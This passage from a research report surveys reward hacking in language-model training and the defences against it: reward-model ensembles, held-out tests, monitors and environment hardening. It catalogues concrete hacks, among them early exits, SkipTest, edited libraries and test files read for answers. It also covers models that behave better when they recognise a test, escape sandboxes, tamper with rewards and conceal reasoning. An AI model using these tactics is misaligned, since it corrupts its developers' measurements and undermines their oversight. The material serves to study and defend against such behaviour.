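The safe divergence budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats. If we ignore p, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the budget, from 6.4 to 12.6 nats, and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

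Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found the best gold score that each proxy could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

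Aouad and colleagues derive their law from information theory and cite Manheim and Garrabrant as background for the general worry. The law provides a way to estimate how much optimisation is too much, which Garrabrant's advice lacked. But they did not test it with human judges or by training a language model with reinforcement learning. It also covers only graders that learn from preferences, whereas much of the training of reasoning models uses tests and answer keys.

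Penalties on divergence are an unlinked match. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm in Gao's experiments, implicitly penalises moving too far from a recent version of the model. Schulman and others published it in July 2017, five months before *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Early stopping is also an unlinked match. It fits the advice to settle for a proxy value that is high but not extreme, but developers justify it by the falling scores they observed.

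*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of its reasoning model R1, for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model, from which the KL penalty measures divergence, with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty therefore restrained how fast the model changed but hardly limited how much it could change overall.

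DeepSeek was much more cautious with learned graders. The last stage of training R1 took 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. In one run with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. Gao and his co-authors had measured the same pattern, and DeepSeek dealt with it by keeping that part of the training short.

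### Combining several graders

The second approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data. The five differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they received the data. For each answer, the researchers combined the five scores in one of three ways:

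- They took the mean.
- They took the lowest score, so that a single sceptical grader could block a reward.
- They took the mean and subtracted a penalty for disagreement, equal to the variance of the scores times a chosen weight.

The table applies these rules to three made-up answers, with a weight of 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
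| Hack that fools one grader | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Hack that fools all five | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Under the mean, the hack that fools one grader scores higher than the sound answer. The other two rules prevent this. None of the three rules helps against a hack that fools all five graders, because they all give it similarly high scores.

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of gold reward model as Gao, and in some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human judges. In best-of-n sampling, using the lowest score or penalising disagreement between graders prevented overoptimisation entirely, but averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the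 lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Going from three graders to four helped, but adding a fifth made little difference.

The drawback is that each extra grader takes more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as its reason for looking for a way to estimate a single grader's uncertainty instead.

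There is also a limit that money cannot remove. In the earlier example, the goal and the grader's error each have variance 1, and an option that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. Suppose that four graders with independent errors give an average score of 3. Averaging divides the error variance by four, so the expected true value is:

3 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4

Now suppose that the graders share half of their error variance, perhaps because they all learned to like long answers. The shared half does not average out. The error variance of the mean is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and the expected true value is:

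3 × 1/(1 + 0.625) = 1.85

Adding more graders of this kind reduces only the part of the error they don't share. Even with an unlimited number, the error variance is still 0.5, so the expected true value is 3/1.5 = 2.0, the same as for two independent graders.

Coste's five graders were trained on the same data and started from the same language model, so they probably shared many errors too. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the last stage of training, with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns from general text. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, and separate pretraining helped more. But even the separately pretrained ensembles left several kinds of reward hacking in place, because all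 their members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a proof of why this happens. As an ensemble grows, training against it approaches the result of training against the average grader. Hacking therefore fades if the average is right, but the model learns any bias that all the graders share.

One might hope that graders from different companies would be more independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

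effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and no number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to more than 2.6. The four graders with half their error in common have a correlation of 0.5 and are equivalent to 1.6 independent graders. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member was more accurate than the panel. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

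Kohli tested judges on a fixed set of questions, many of which people also disagree about, so the numbers may not carry over to training. A panel could well do worse in training, because a model learns to produce whatever earns reward, and mistakes that every grader makes earn it most reliably. A fixed set of questions contains such mistakes only by chance.

Ensembles partly match Garrabrant's advice, but have no documented link to it. For the regressional case, he recommended a proxy that tracks the goal more closely, and an average of several graders does this better than any one of them. The disagreement penalty also suits the extremal case, since graders tend to disagree about unfamiliar answers. But he meant his second proxy as a separate check, and an ensemble uses all its graders in the reward. Coste and colleagues say they took the idea from wider machine learning, citing work on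 ensembles going back to 2000. They cite neither *Goodhart Taxonomy* nor its 2018 sequel, though they built on Gao's experiments and may well have met the categories there. The 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues had also already included combined rewards.

### Judges and rubrics in reasoning-model training

Developers of reasoning models now often use a language model to judge answers when a task has no answer key. There is little public evidence that they have several judges vote on the same answer during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders published up to September 2026. Two of these studied combining judges, and neither tested this during reinforcement learning.

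DeepSeek did something similar at an earlier stage, when building training data for its helpfulness reward model. Guo and colleagues had the company's V3 model compare each pair of answers four times, shuffled which answer came first, and averaged the verdicts. Shuffling removes errors that depend on the order, but not V3's other biases, which all four verdicts share.

DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. This comes close to Garrabrant's advice on causal Goodhart, which was to check that the proxy really causes the goal, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used length as their example of that category. DeepSeek said only that it aimed to reduce "length-related biases", so this is another case where a fix matched the advice for a category but the developer did not link the two.

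R1's final reward summed separate rewards for correct reasoning, helpfulness or safety, and keeping to one language. These rewards measure different things, so they do not correct one another's errors as the members of an ensemble might.

The most common way to use many criteria is a rubric, a list of points that a judge checks one by one. A single judge usually checks all the points, so its errors can affect the whole list, and a ten-point rubric is not equivalent to ten graders. Mahmoud and colleagues, in a study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, used rubrics to train models on medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited points that the answers did not deserve grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it showed no such trend. Yet judges who worked without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. The strong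 judge had applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out things that mattered.

Single judges can also fail in cruder ways. Zhao and colleagues found some that approved an answer that was just a colon. When they trained a model against a judge with this kind of weakness, 94% of the model's answers came to consist only of the words "Thought Process:". Judges from several companies wrongly accepted such openings, at average rates from 6% to 81%. Requiring every judge on a panel to approve an answer would block many of these, but not the ones that fool every judge.

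The survey's main conclusion is that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Let a grader wrongly accept a share a of bad answers and wrongly reject a share b of good ones, at random. Theory predicts that the model then learns at a rate proportional to:

J = 1 − a − b

If the grader gets 40% of verdicts backwards, J is 0.2, so the model learns slowly but still in the right direction. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and their model still reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. When Egashira and colleagues gave a checker a single loophole, so that the trigger "python" made it accept a wrong answer, the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

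This is close to Garrabrant's central idea. Random errors behave like the noise in regressional Goodhart, and loopholes like his more dangerous categories. However, Gupta and Joshi took the distinction from experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Their 81 references include Gao's paper but nothing by Garrabrant. Researchers who study faulty graders seem to have reached a similar division by watching training runs fail.

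### DeepSeek-R1's choice of rules over learned rewards

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided the problem by not using learned graders. Guo and colleagues rewarded R1-Zero by fixed rules. A mathematics answer had to appear in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the known result, and code had to pass a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. They explain this choice by their own observation that "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement ...", and add that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates training.

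Both reasons are practical, and neither depends on a Goodhart category. The choice fits the advice for regressional Goodhart, which is to use a proxy more closely tied to the goal, and it looks a little like Garrabrant's very simple proxy. But answer keys and program tests are much older than the taxonomy, and DeepSeek explains its choice by what went wrong in training. The grade is again "unlinked match".

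DeepSeek still used a model judge when collecting examples for a later round of supervised training. Guo and colleagues had V3 compare some answers with the reference solution and kept only those it marked correct. Filtering a batch of finished answers puts much less optimisation pressure on a judge than supplying the reward for thousands of training steps.

The evidence since then mostly supports their choice. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers accepted by rule-based mathematics checkers are correct, although the checkers also reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of formatting. Wrong rejections slow learning but seldom lead the model to learn bad habits. When Huang and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a fine-tuned judge, the model learned to fool the judge after about 450 steps, whereas the checker only limited the model's final accuracy.

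Grading rules are hard to specify for tasks such as writing, so DeepSeek relied there on human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A rule can also consistently check the wrong thing. Helff and colleagues set logic puzzles in which the model had to find a general rule that explained some examples, but the checker tested only whether the examples were labelled correctly. Models trained against it learned to list the labels one by one, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

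## Held-out and hidden tests

Test suites and answer keys avoid many weaknesses of learned graders, but a model can still special-case any test it can see, so developers keep some tests back. A hidden test is one the model cannot see, and a held-out test is a hidden test that also gives no reward in training.

### Splitting the tests

The developer divides a task's tests into two sets, shows the model one set or neither, and rewards it on one of them. The developer then runs the model's finished program on the other set and compares the scores. A program that solves the task should do about equally well on both. The fake prime-counting function from earlier passes its visible tests, for n = 10 and n = 100, but fails a held-out test with n = 50, where the answer is 15.

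For *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They treated a program as suspect if it passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test, and then read each suspect program. Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, produced six suspect programs on 145 clearly specified problems. One had hard-coded its answers. Three used heuristics, such as solving small inputs by brute force and returning a fixed guess for large ones. The other two were honest attempts that each failed one held-out test.

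The held-out tests also missed some bad programs. Three more heuristic programs passed every test because the problem's tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Two hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests, so the comparison did not flag them.

A random split cannot expose a gap in the tests that both halves share. Suppose a program returns 0 for every large input, and 0 is the right answer for 95% of large inputs. It has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing ten held-out tests with large inputs. With 50 such tests, the chance falls to 8%. But if every large input in the suite happens to have the answer 0, the program will pass those tests however the developer splits them. Gabor and colleagues suggest asking a strong model to write more comprehensive tests, which might cover some of these gaps.

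### What a gap means

Honest programs also fail held-out tests, so a gap between one program's visible and held-out results is weak evidence of hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this point about an experiment with up to three visible tests per problem. Its monitor counts a program as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that could not generalise. The hacking rate is the share of such programs among those that pass the visible tests. Dividing by all programs would give a rate of zero to a model too weak to pass any visible tests. However, the rate leaves out failed attempts to cheat, like the two hard-coded programs in *EvilGenie*.

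A gap between public and held-out scores can also appear without dishonesty or bugs. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data than on public data. Regressional Goodhart would produce this pattern, because an agent that tries several versions and submits the one with the best public score has selected partly for luck. The median gap was significantly larger in the hacked runs, but the judge that labeled runs as hacked had already seen the held-out scores, so the comparison shows only that its labels were consistent with those scores.

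*SpecBench* (2026) found that both weak and strong models scored close to the maximum on visible tests in long coding projects. The weaker models did much worse on the held-out tests, and even the strongest had some gap between the two scores. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but part of it probably reflects unfinished work. A model can make each feature pass its own test without building the underlying system that makes the features work together.

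Researchers who know the loophole can test for it more directly. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, graded each program with both a secure verifier and an exploitable one, and measured hacking by the difference in reward. But many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable verifier's weak tests had missed. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) similarly counts a response as a hack if it earns the reward with the loophole present and fails without it. When the loophole is a hint that contains the answer, the researchers replace it with a wrong hint, which is a stricter check than deleting it. Held-out tests are less precise, but they can reveal hacks that nobody anticipated.

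### Why rewarding a hidden test spoils it as a check

Developers can also use hidden tests as the reward. This makes hard-coding much harder, since the model does not know which inputs to prepare for. But training then reinforces anything that passes the hidden tests, including the program that returns 0 for every large input, on the 60% of problems where that works. The developer sees a high pass rate and has no unrewarded score to compare it with, so they need another set of tests that does not count toward the reward. Ten fresh tests per problem from the same source would catch about 40% of the programs that return 0 for every large input.

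A held-out test can lose its value even if it never enters the reward. Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and runs each on 400 hidden tests. Every checkpoint has a true pass rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.025

That is 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 100 scores will on average be 2.5 standard errors above the truth:

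2.5 × 2.5 points ≈ 6.3 points

The developer picks a checkpoint that appears to pass 56% of tests but really passes 50%, even though no cheating has occurred. The overestimate would be about 3.1 points with 1,600 tests, and about 3.8 points with 400 tests but only ten checkpoints.

Real checkpoints from one training run tend to pass and fail the same tests, which reduces the overestimate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 and falls to about 3.1 points.

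Checkpoints also differ in quality. If their true pass rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the errors are again independent, the scores have a standard deviation of √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 points. The best of 100 then averages 8.9 points above the mean. Half of that lead, about 4.4 points, is true quality, so choosing the top scorer is still the right decision. But its score of 59% overstates its true pass rate, and running it on 400 new tests would give about 54% on average. Garrabrant recommended using a second proxy this way, as a measurement taken after the choice.

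The same problem arises when a team keeps revising its training until the gap on a particular held-out set closes. The final revision may have removed the hacking, or it may just happen to suit those tests.

### How Anthropic uses hidden tests

Anthropic measures reward hacking on a set of coding tasks prone to it with held-out tests and, separately, with a classifier that flags suspicious behaviour. Gabor and colleagues compare their own results with the rates in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4 had a hacking rate of 5% by the held-out tests and 14% by the classifier, while Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1% by both.

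It is unclear whether the 5% is a share of all tasks or only of those where the program passed the visible tests. In *EvilGenie*, the same model's rate is 4.2% by the first measure and 8.7% by the second. The difference between 5% and 14% is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic gave few details of its classifier. Some hacks may have passed the held-out tests, or the classifier may have used a wider definition of reward hacking. The definition alone can change the rate substantially. When Gabor and colleagues had GPT-5 judge Sonnet 4's programs, it marked 4.5% as strict reward hacking and 25.3% when heuristics were included.

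As the judge, GPT-5 wrongly flagged only one program on the clearly specified problems and missed no hack that the researchers know of. They found it so much better than held-out tests that they stopped using the tests when they extended the benchmark to more models. They still think held-out tests are useful as a first filter, because the tests take little compute and are less vulnerable to text written into a program to manipulate the judge. They also warn that judges have done worse on larger codebases than on contest problems.

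Models in training often search for material that would give away the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a search of training episodes for attempts to obtain hidden tests or ready-made answers that the task had not supplied. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, each model made such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Training rewarded the cheating far less often. On a large family of coding environments, it did so in about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models. Anthropic cautions that whether an attempt is bad depends heavily on context. Still, if even a modest share of the attempts were aimed at hidden tests, leaving those tests out of the prompt would not be enough to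 keep them secret.

Models also infer that hidden graders exist. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about a grader the prompt had not mentioned in most of the longer coding episodes, and the rate stayed fairly constant through training. Anthropic does not think the model exploited the grader in most of these cases. For ordinary hidden tests, the awareness may be harmless, because a model that expects unknown tests and can't find them has a good reason to write a program that works.

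Anthropic tries to keep its evaluations of the finished model separate from training. Unless it notes otherwise, the evaluations do not reuse training tools, prompts or detailed scenarios, because overlap could make the results less reliable. Many also cover behaviour that training does not directly target.

### Tests that the model can recognise

Keeping a test's contents secret can also fail if the model recognises that it is a test. In the experiment by peralice described earlier, adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but barely changed Fable 5.1's.

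The environment was a honeypot, meaning its designers had planted an opportunity to cheat. It was fairly obvious, so Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognised it even without the added line, and 34% may be too low. Across the unfinished benchmark that peralice's group is building from such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, with almost all the cheating in two environments. The next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%.

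As a control, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task from an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose grader had accidental flaws, and raised the target score so that honest work would not easily reach it. Fable 5.2 cheated by doing an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader measured and by tuning its solution to the evaluation data. In peralice's tentative view, Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and most of its apparent improvement is on honeypots. One control task is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it fits the effect of the added line.

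Recognition can also distort a comparison between versions. Without the line, cheating fell from 57% in Fable 5.1 to 34% in Fable 5.2, a 40% reduction. With the line, it fell from 53% to 7%, an 87% reduction. A developer whose tests were recognizable as tests would therefore report more than twice as much progress as one whose tests were not.

Held-out tests are less vulnerable than honeypots to a model that suspects it is being evaluated, but they are not immune. A function that returns memorised answers for n = 10 and n = 100 will fail at n = 50 whether or not the model expected a test. But if the model avoids hacking whenever it suspects an evaluation, the tests will correctly find no hacks, and the developer will underestimate how often the model hacks elsewhere.

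Anthropic's measurements suggest that recognising a test often affects how a model behaves. An automated investigator reads the model's internal states during simulated scenarios, and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, placed honeypots in production codebases and gave models goals that conflicted with their developers'. Awareness of the evaluation usually suppressed misbehaviour, though some models misbehaved despite recognising the honeypot. The study concerned covert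 scheming, so its results may not apply to reward hacking, but they are consistent with peralice's.

### The source of the fix

Held-out tests match two pieces of Garrabrant's advice. Used as a check after training, they are the second proxy he recommended for regressional Goodhart. Withholding them from the model follows his advice to hide the proxy from an adversary. When hidden tests supply the reward, only the advice about secrecy applies, because the tests are no longer an independent check.

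Held-out and hidden tests are both much older than the taxonomy. Garrabrant pointed to test data as a familiar example, and statisticians had for decades been checking predictions on data they had not used for fitting. Mervyn Stone's paper on cross-validation, which became a standard reference, appeared in 1974. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that opened in 2006, contestants could see their scores on one half of a secret set of ratings, while the other half decided the winner. The organisers did not reveal which ratings belonged to which half. They combined a second measure with secrecy to stop contestants from tuning their entries to the deciding data.

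Software researchers had also seen reward hacking in program repair before 2017. Gabor and colleagues trace perhaps the first recorded case to a 2013 talk by Westley Weimer about GenProg, which repaired programs by imitating evolution. Asked to fix a sorting program, GenProg produced one that returned an empty list, because the tests checked only that the output was in order. In 2015, Smith, Barr, Le Goues and Brun published *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, in which they had GenProg and a similar system repair programs using one set of tests, then judged the repairs on another. They called it overfitting when a repair passed the first set but failed the second. Researchers now use essentially the same procedure for reasoning models.

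The reasons given in the recent documents point to the same background. *Countdown-Code* hides tests "to emulate a realistic competitive programming environment", and programming contests have long judged entries on tests that contestants cannot see. Gabor and colleagues describe held-out tests as a baseline for detecting overfitting or reward hacking, and cite nothing by Garrabrant. Anthropic separates evaluations from training because of the ordinary worry about contaminated test data.

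Developers commonly choose the held-out tests by randomly splitting one test suite, which is also closer to machine-learning habit than to the taxonomy. Garrabrant recommended a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. A random split makes the sampling errors independent, but both sets still share the suite's blind spots. A developer following his advice would have had reason to get the second set from a different author. The grade is "unlinked match", and both the second measure and the secrecy have a well-documented older source.

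## Hardening the training environment

Hidden tests don't stop a model whose code exits before any test runs. To stop it, the developer has to change the environment so that the hack no longer earns reward, which developers call hardening. Much as with a software bug, someone finds the hack in the training records, reproduces it, blocks it and confirms that honest solutions still pass. Training then continues, or restarts from an earlier copy of the model.

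### Finding hacks while a model trains

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI found and patched hacks while training what was then its most advanced model. The model had to add features to code repositories so that all the tests passed. An older model, GPT-4o, read the newer model's reasoning and actions and flagged signs of cheating.

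Two hacks spread to nearly every environment. In one, the model's code exited early with a success code. In the other, it raised SkipTest, an exception that makes Python's test framework skip a test. The team patched the bug behind each hack after noticing it, and the hacking rate fell quickly.

Once both hacks were known, a simple text search could find instances of them, so the researchers could measure what share the monitor had caught. The monitor caught 95% when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs.

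A developer who means to patch a bug needs to catch it only once. If a monitor catches each instance with probability r, independently, it catches at least one of n instances with probability:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Without the reasoning, the monitor caught 40% of the early exits. At that rate, it would have a 99.4% chance of catching a hack at least once if the hack occurred ten times, but only a 64% chance if it occurred twice. With the reasoning, the monitor caught 93%, which raises the chance for two occurrences to 99.5%. A good monitor therefore matters most for rare hacks. OpenAI's staff spotted the early exit on their own at the same time as the monitor did, but the monitor was first to find the SkipTest hack.

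The rarer hacks exploited flaws in particular problems. Baker and colleagues list five kinds:

- The model wrote placeholder code where the tests barely covered the feature.
- It changed functions in libraries that the tests relied on. OpenAI already barred it from editing the tests and the testing framework, but had left these libraries open.
- It decompiled a copy of the reference solution that somebody had failed to remove.
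- It created its own version of a whole library, such as the data-analysis library pandas, to replace the checking functions inside.
- Its program read the test files while running and extracted the expected answers.

They take this variety as a sign of how hard it is to anticipate every exploit.

Patching can also favour hacks that the monitor cannot detect. Suppose the monitor can detect 950 of 1,000 rewarded hacks and always misses the other 50. After the developer patches the 950, the other 50 still earn reward, but the monitor flags nothing. Baker and colleagues call this pressure towards undetected hacks very slight and had found no evidence of it. It is weaker than the pressure from penalising the model for suspicious reasoning, which can teach it to hide its intentions.

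### Blocking a hack

Monitors raise false alarms, so an engineer first reruns the flagged program in a fresh copy of the environment and checks whether it earns the reward without doing the task. The saved program can later be used to test a patch, which should stop it from earning the reward.

The usual patches are simple. The developer can copy the model's finished files to a separate machine and run the tests there, make the test files read-only, or delete leaked answers. In Thaman's example of a leak, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. Instead, it found an index file meant for the grader and copied the identifiers from it in two steps. Once the folder containing that file was removed, o3 solved the task honestly.

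This example comes from the Reward Hacking Benchmark, which also measures how well such patches work. Thaman applied four kinds of hardening, first separately and then together, and averaged the share of runs with a detected exploit across 13 models.

| Hardening | What changes | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | The grader's scripts and data sit in the model's workspace | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | File names vary, or a random code must carry through every step | 5.2% |
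| Step verification | The grader recomputes or checks intermediate results | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | Answers and other grading data leave the workspace | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | The grader runs elsewhere, protects its files and rejects malformed output | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

Together, the four measures cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%. The models completed 82.8% of tasks in the hardened environments and 83.2% in the originals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

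Thaman concludes that the measures complement one another. If each blocked its share of hacks independently of the others, the remaining rate would be:

6.5% × (5.2/6.5) × (4.4/6.5) × (4.1/6.5) × (3.8/6.5) = 1.3%

The measured 0.8% is a little better than independence predicts, but the 95% interval for the reduction, 4.8 to 6.6 points, includes the predicted 5.2. The results therefore fit four independent filters, and a developer who can use only one would do best to move the grader out of the workspace.

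### How many hacks remain

In 100,000 attempts, hardening would reduce flagged runs from 6,500 to 800, leaving 800 rewarded hacks if every remaining flagged run earned its reward. The true number could be lower, because Thaman's rules also flag failed exploits, such as attempts to crash the grader, and 3 of 50 flagged runs that Thaman checked by hand were false alarms. It could also be much higher. Thaman found no hacks among 50 unflagged runs, but that sample is too small to rule out hacks in 5.8% of unflagged runs, which would add about 5,800. For comparison, Anthropic reported a 0.06% rate of rewarded cheating in Mythos 5.1's coding environments, or 60 in 100,000.

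Even 800 hacks could matter in training. If a model makes eight attempts at each task and hacks 0.8% of the time, 6.2% of tasks (1 − 0.992⁸) will contain at least one hack. The training update weights a hack by its reward minus the average reward across the eight attempts. If the other seven attempts pass honestly, the average is 1 and the hack gets a weight of 1 − 1 = 0. If they all fail, the average is 0.125 and the hack gets a weight of 0.875. Training therefore reinforces the surviving hacks most on tasks that the model can't yet solve.

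Models hack more on harder tasks. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without adding new ways to cheat, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a change as small as Sonnet's is weak evidence about a single model.

These results all come from models that had already been trained. The benchmark shows that hardening removes opportunities to cheat, but Thaman did not train a model in the hardened environments to see what it would learn.

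### Anthropic's rollback, freeze and pause

Patching hacks as they appear becomes difficult when a company creates environments faster than it can check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening during the development of Claude Mythos Preview.

In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts had mentioned a reviewer, but the model was also writing these notes on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments so that it would not learn them again. Changing the environments alone might have left some of the behaviour in place, since the notes had already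 spread beyond the tasks where the model had learned to write them.

By spring, automated monitors were reviewing every environment before and during training, but a person had to judge each flag. Hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than they could be fixed. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to conceal that reasoning. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, made rewards and environments follow an agreed specification, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training.

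During the freeze, over 10% of the environments were flagged. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the share that a model could hack was presumably smaller. Anthropic also says that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

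On August 31, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had also paused higher-risk training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the environment, and adapted the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most training had resumed by the announcement, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier. OpenAI has made a similar change. According to Fortune (2026), its new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

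Anthropic gives experimental evidence that training in flawed environments does harm. It trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated system meant to contain it), attacked other computers and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did nothing as severe. But Anthropic did not report training a second copy on repaired versions of the 80 environments, which would have measured the benefit of hardening directly.

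In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reports that biased reasoning had decreased across successive production models. It hypothesizes, with some supporting evidence, that updated training environments led to the decrease.

### Automating attack and repair

People cannot closely inspect thousands of environments, so some researchers have used models to do it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) presented one such method and asked whether a weaker model could harden an environment against a stronger one, as a developer must do when preparing to train the next model.

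Their method first moves the grader into a separate sandbox, which receives only the files the task asks for. A loop of attack and repair then begins. One copy of the weaker model, the hacker, can read the grader's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second copy, the fixer, proposes a patch, which must pass three checks:

1. A reviewer confirms that the patch does not weaken the tests or change the task.
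2. Known honest solutions still earn the reward.
3. A fresh model, which has not seen the grader or the reference solution, can still solve the task.

The hacker then attacks the patched version, for up to 15 rounds.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to harden 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and then asked stronger models to attack them. The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rates per attempt.

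| What Opus 5 was asked to do | Original | Separate grader | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheat, with no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat, with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheat, with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The researchers told the models to cheat, so these rates show how easily a model that tries to cheat could exploit the tasks. Models cheat much less often unprompted. Hardening cost about $1.45 per task. After hardening, Opus 5 still succeeded in nearly two-thirds of its attempts when it could read the grader's code, so these environments are not secure.

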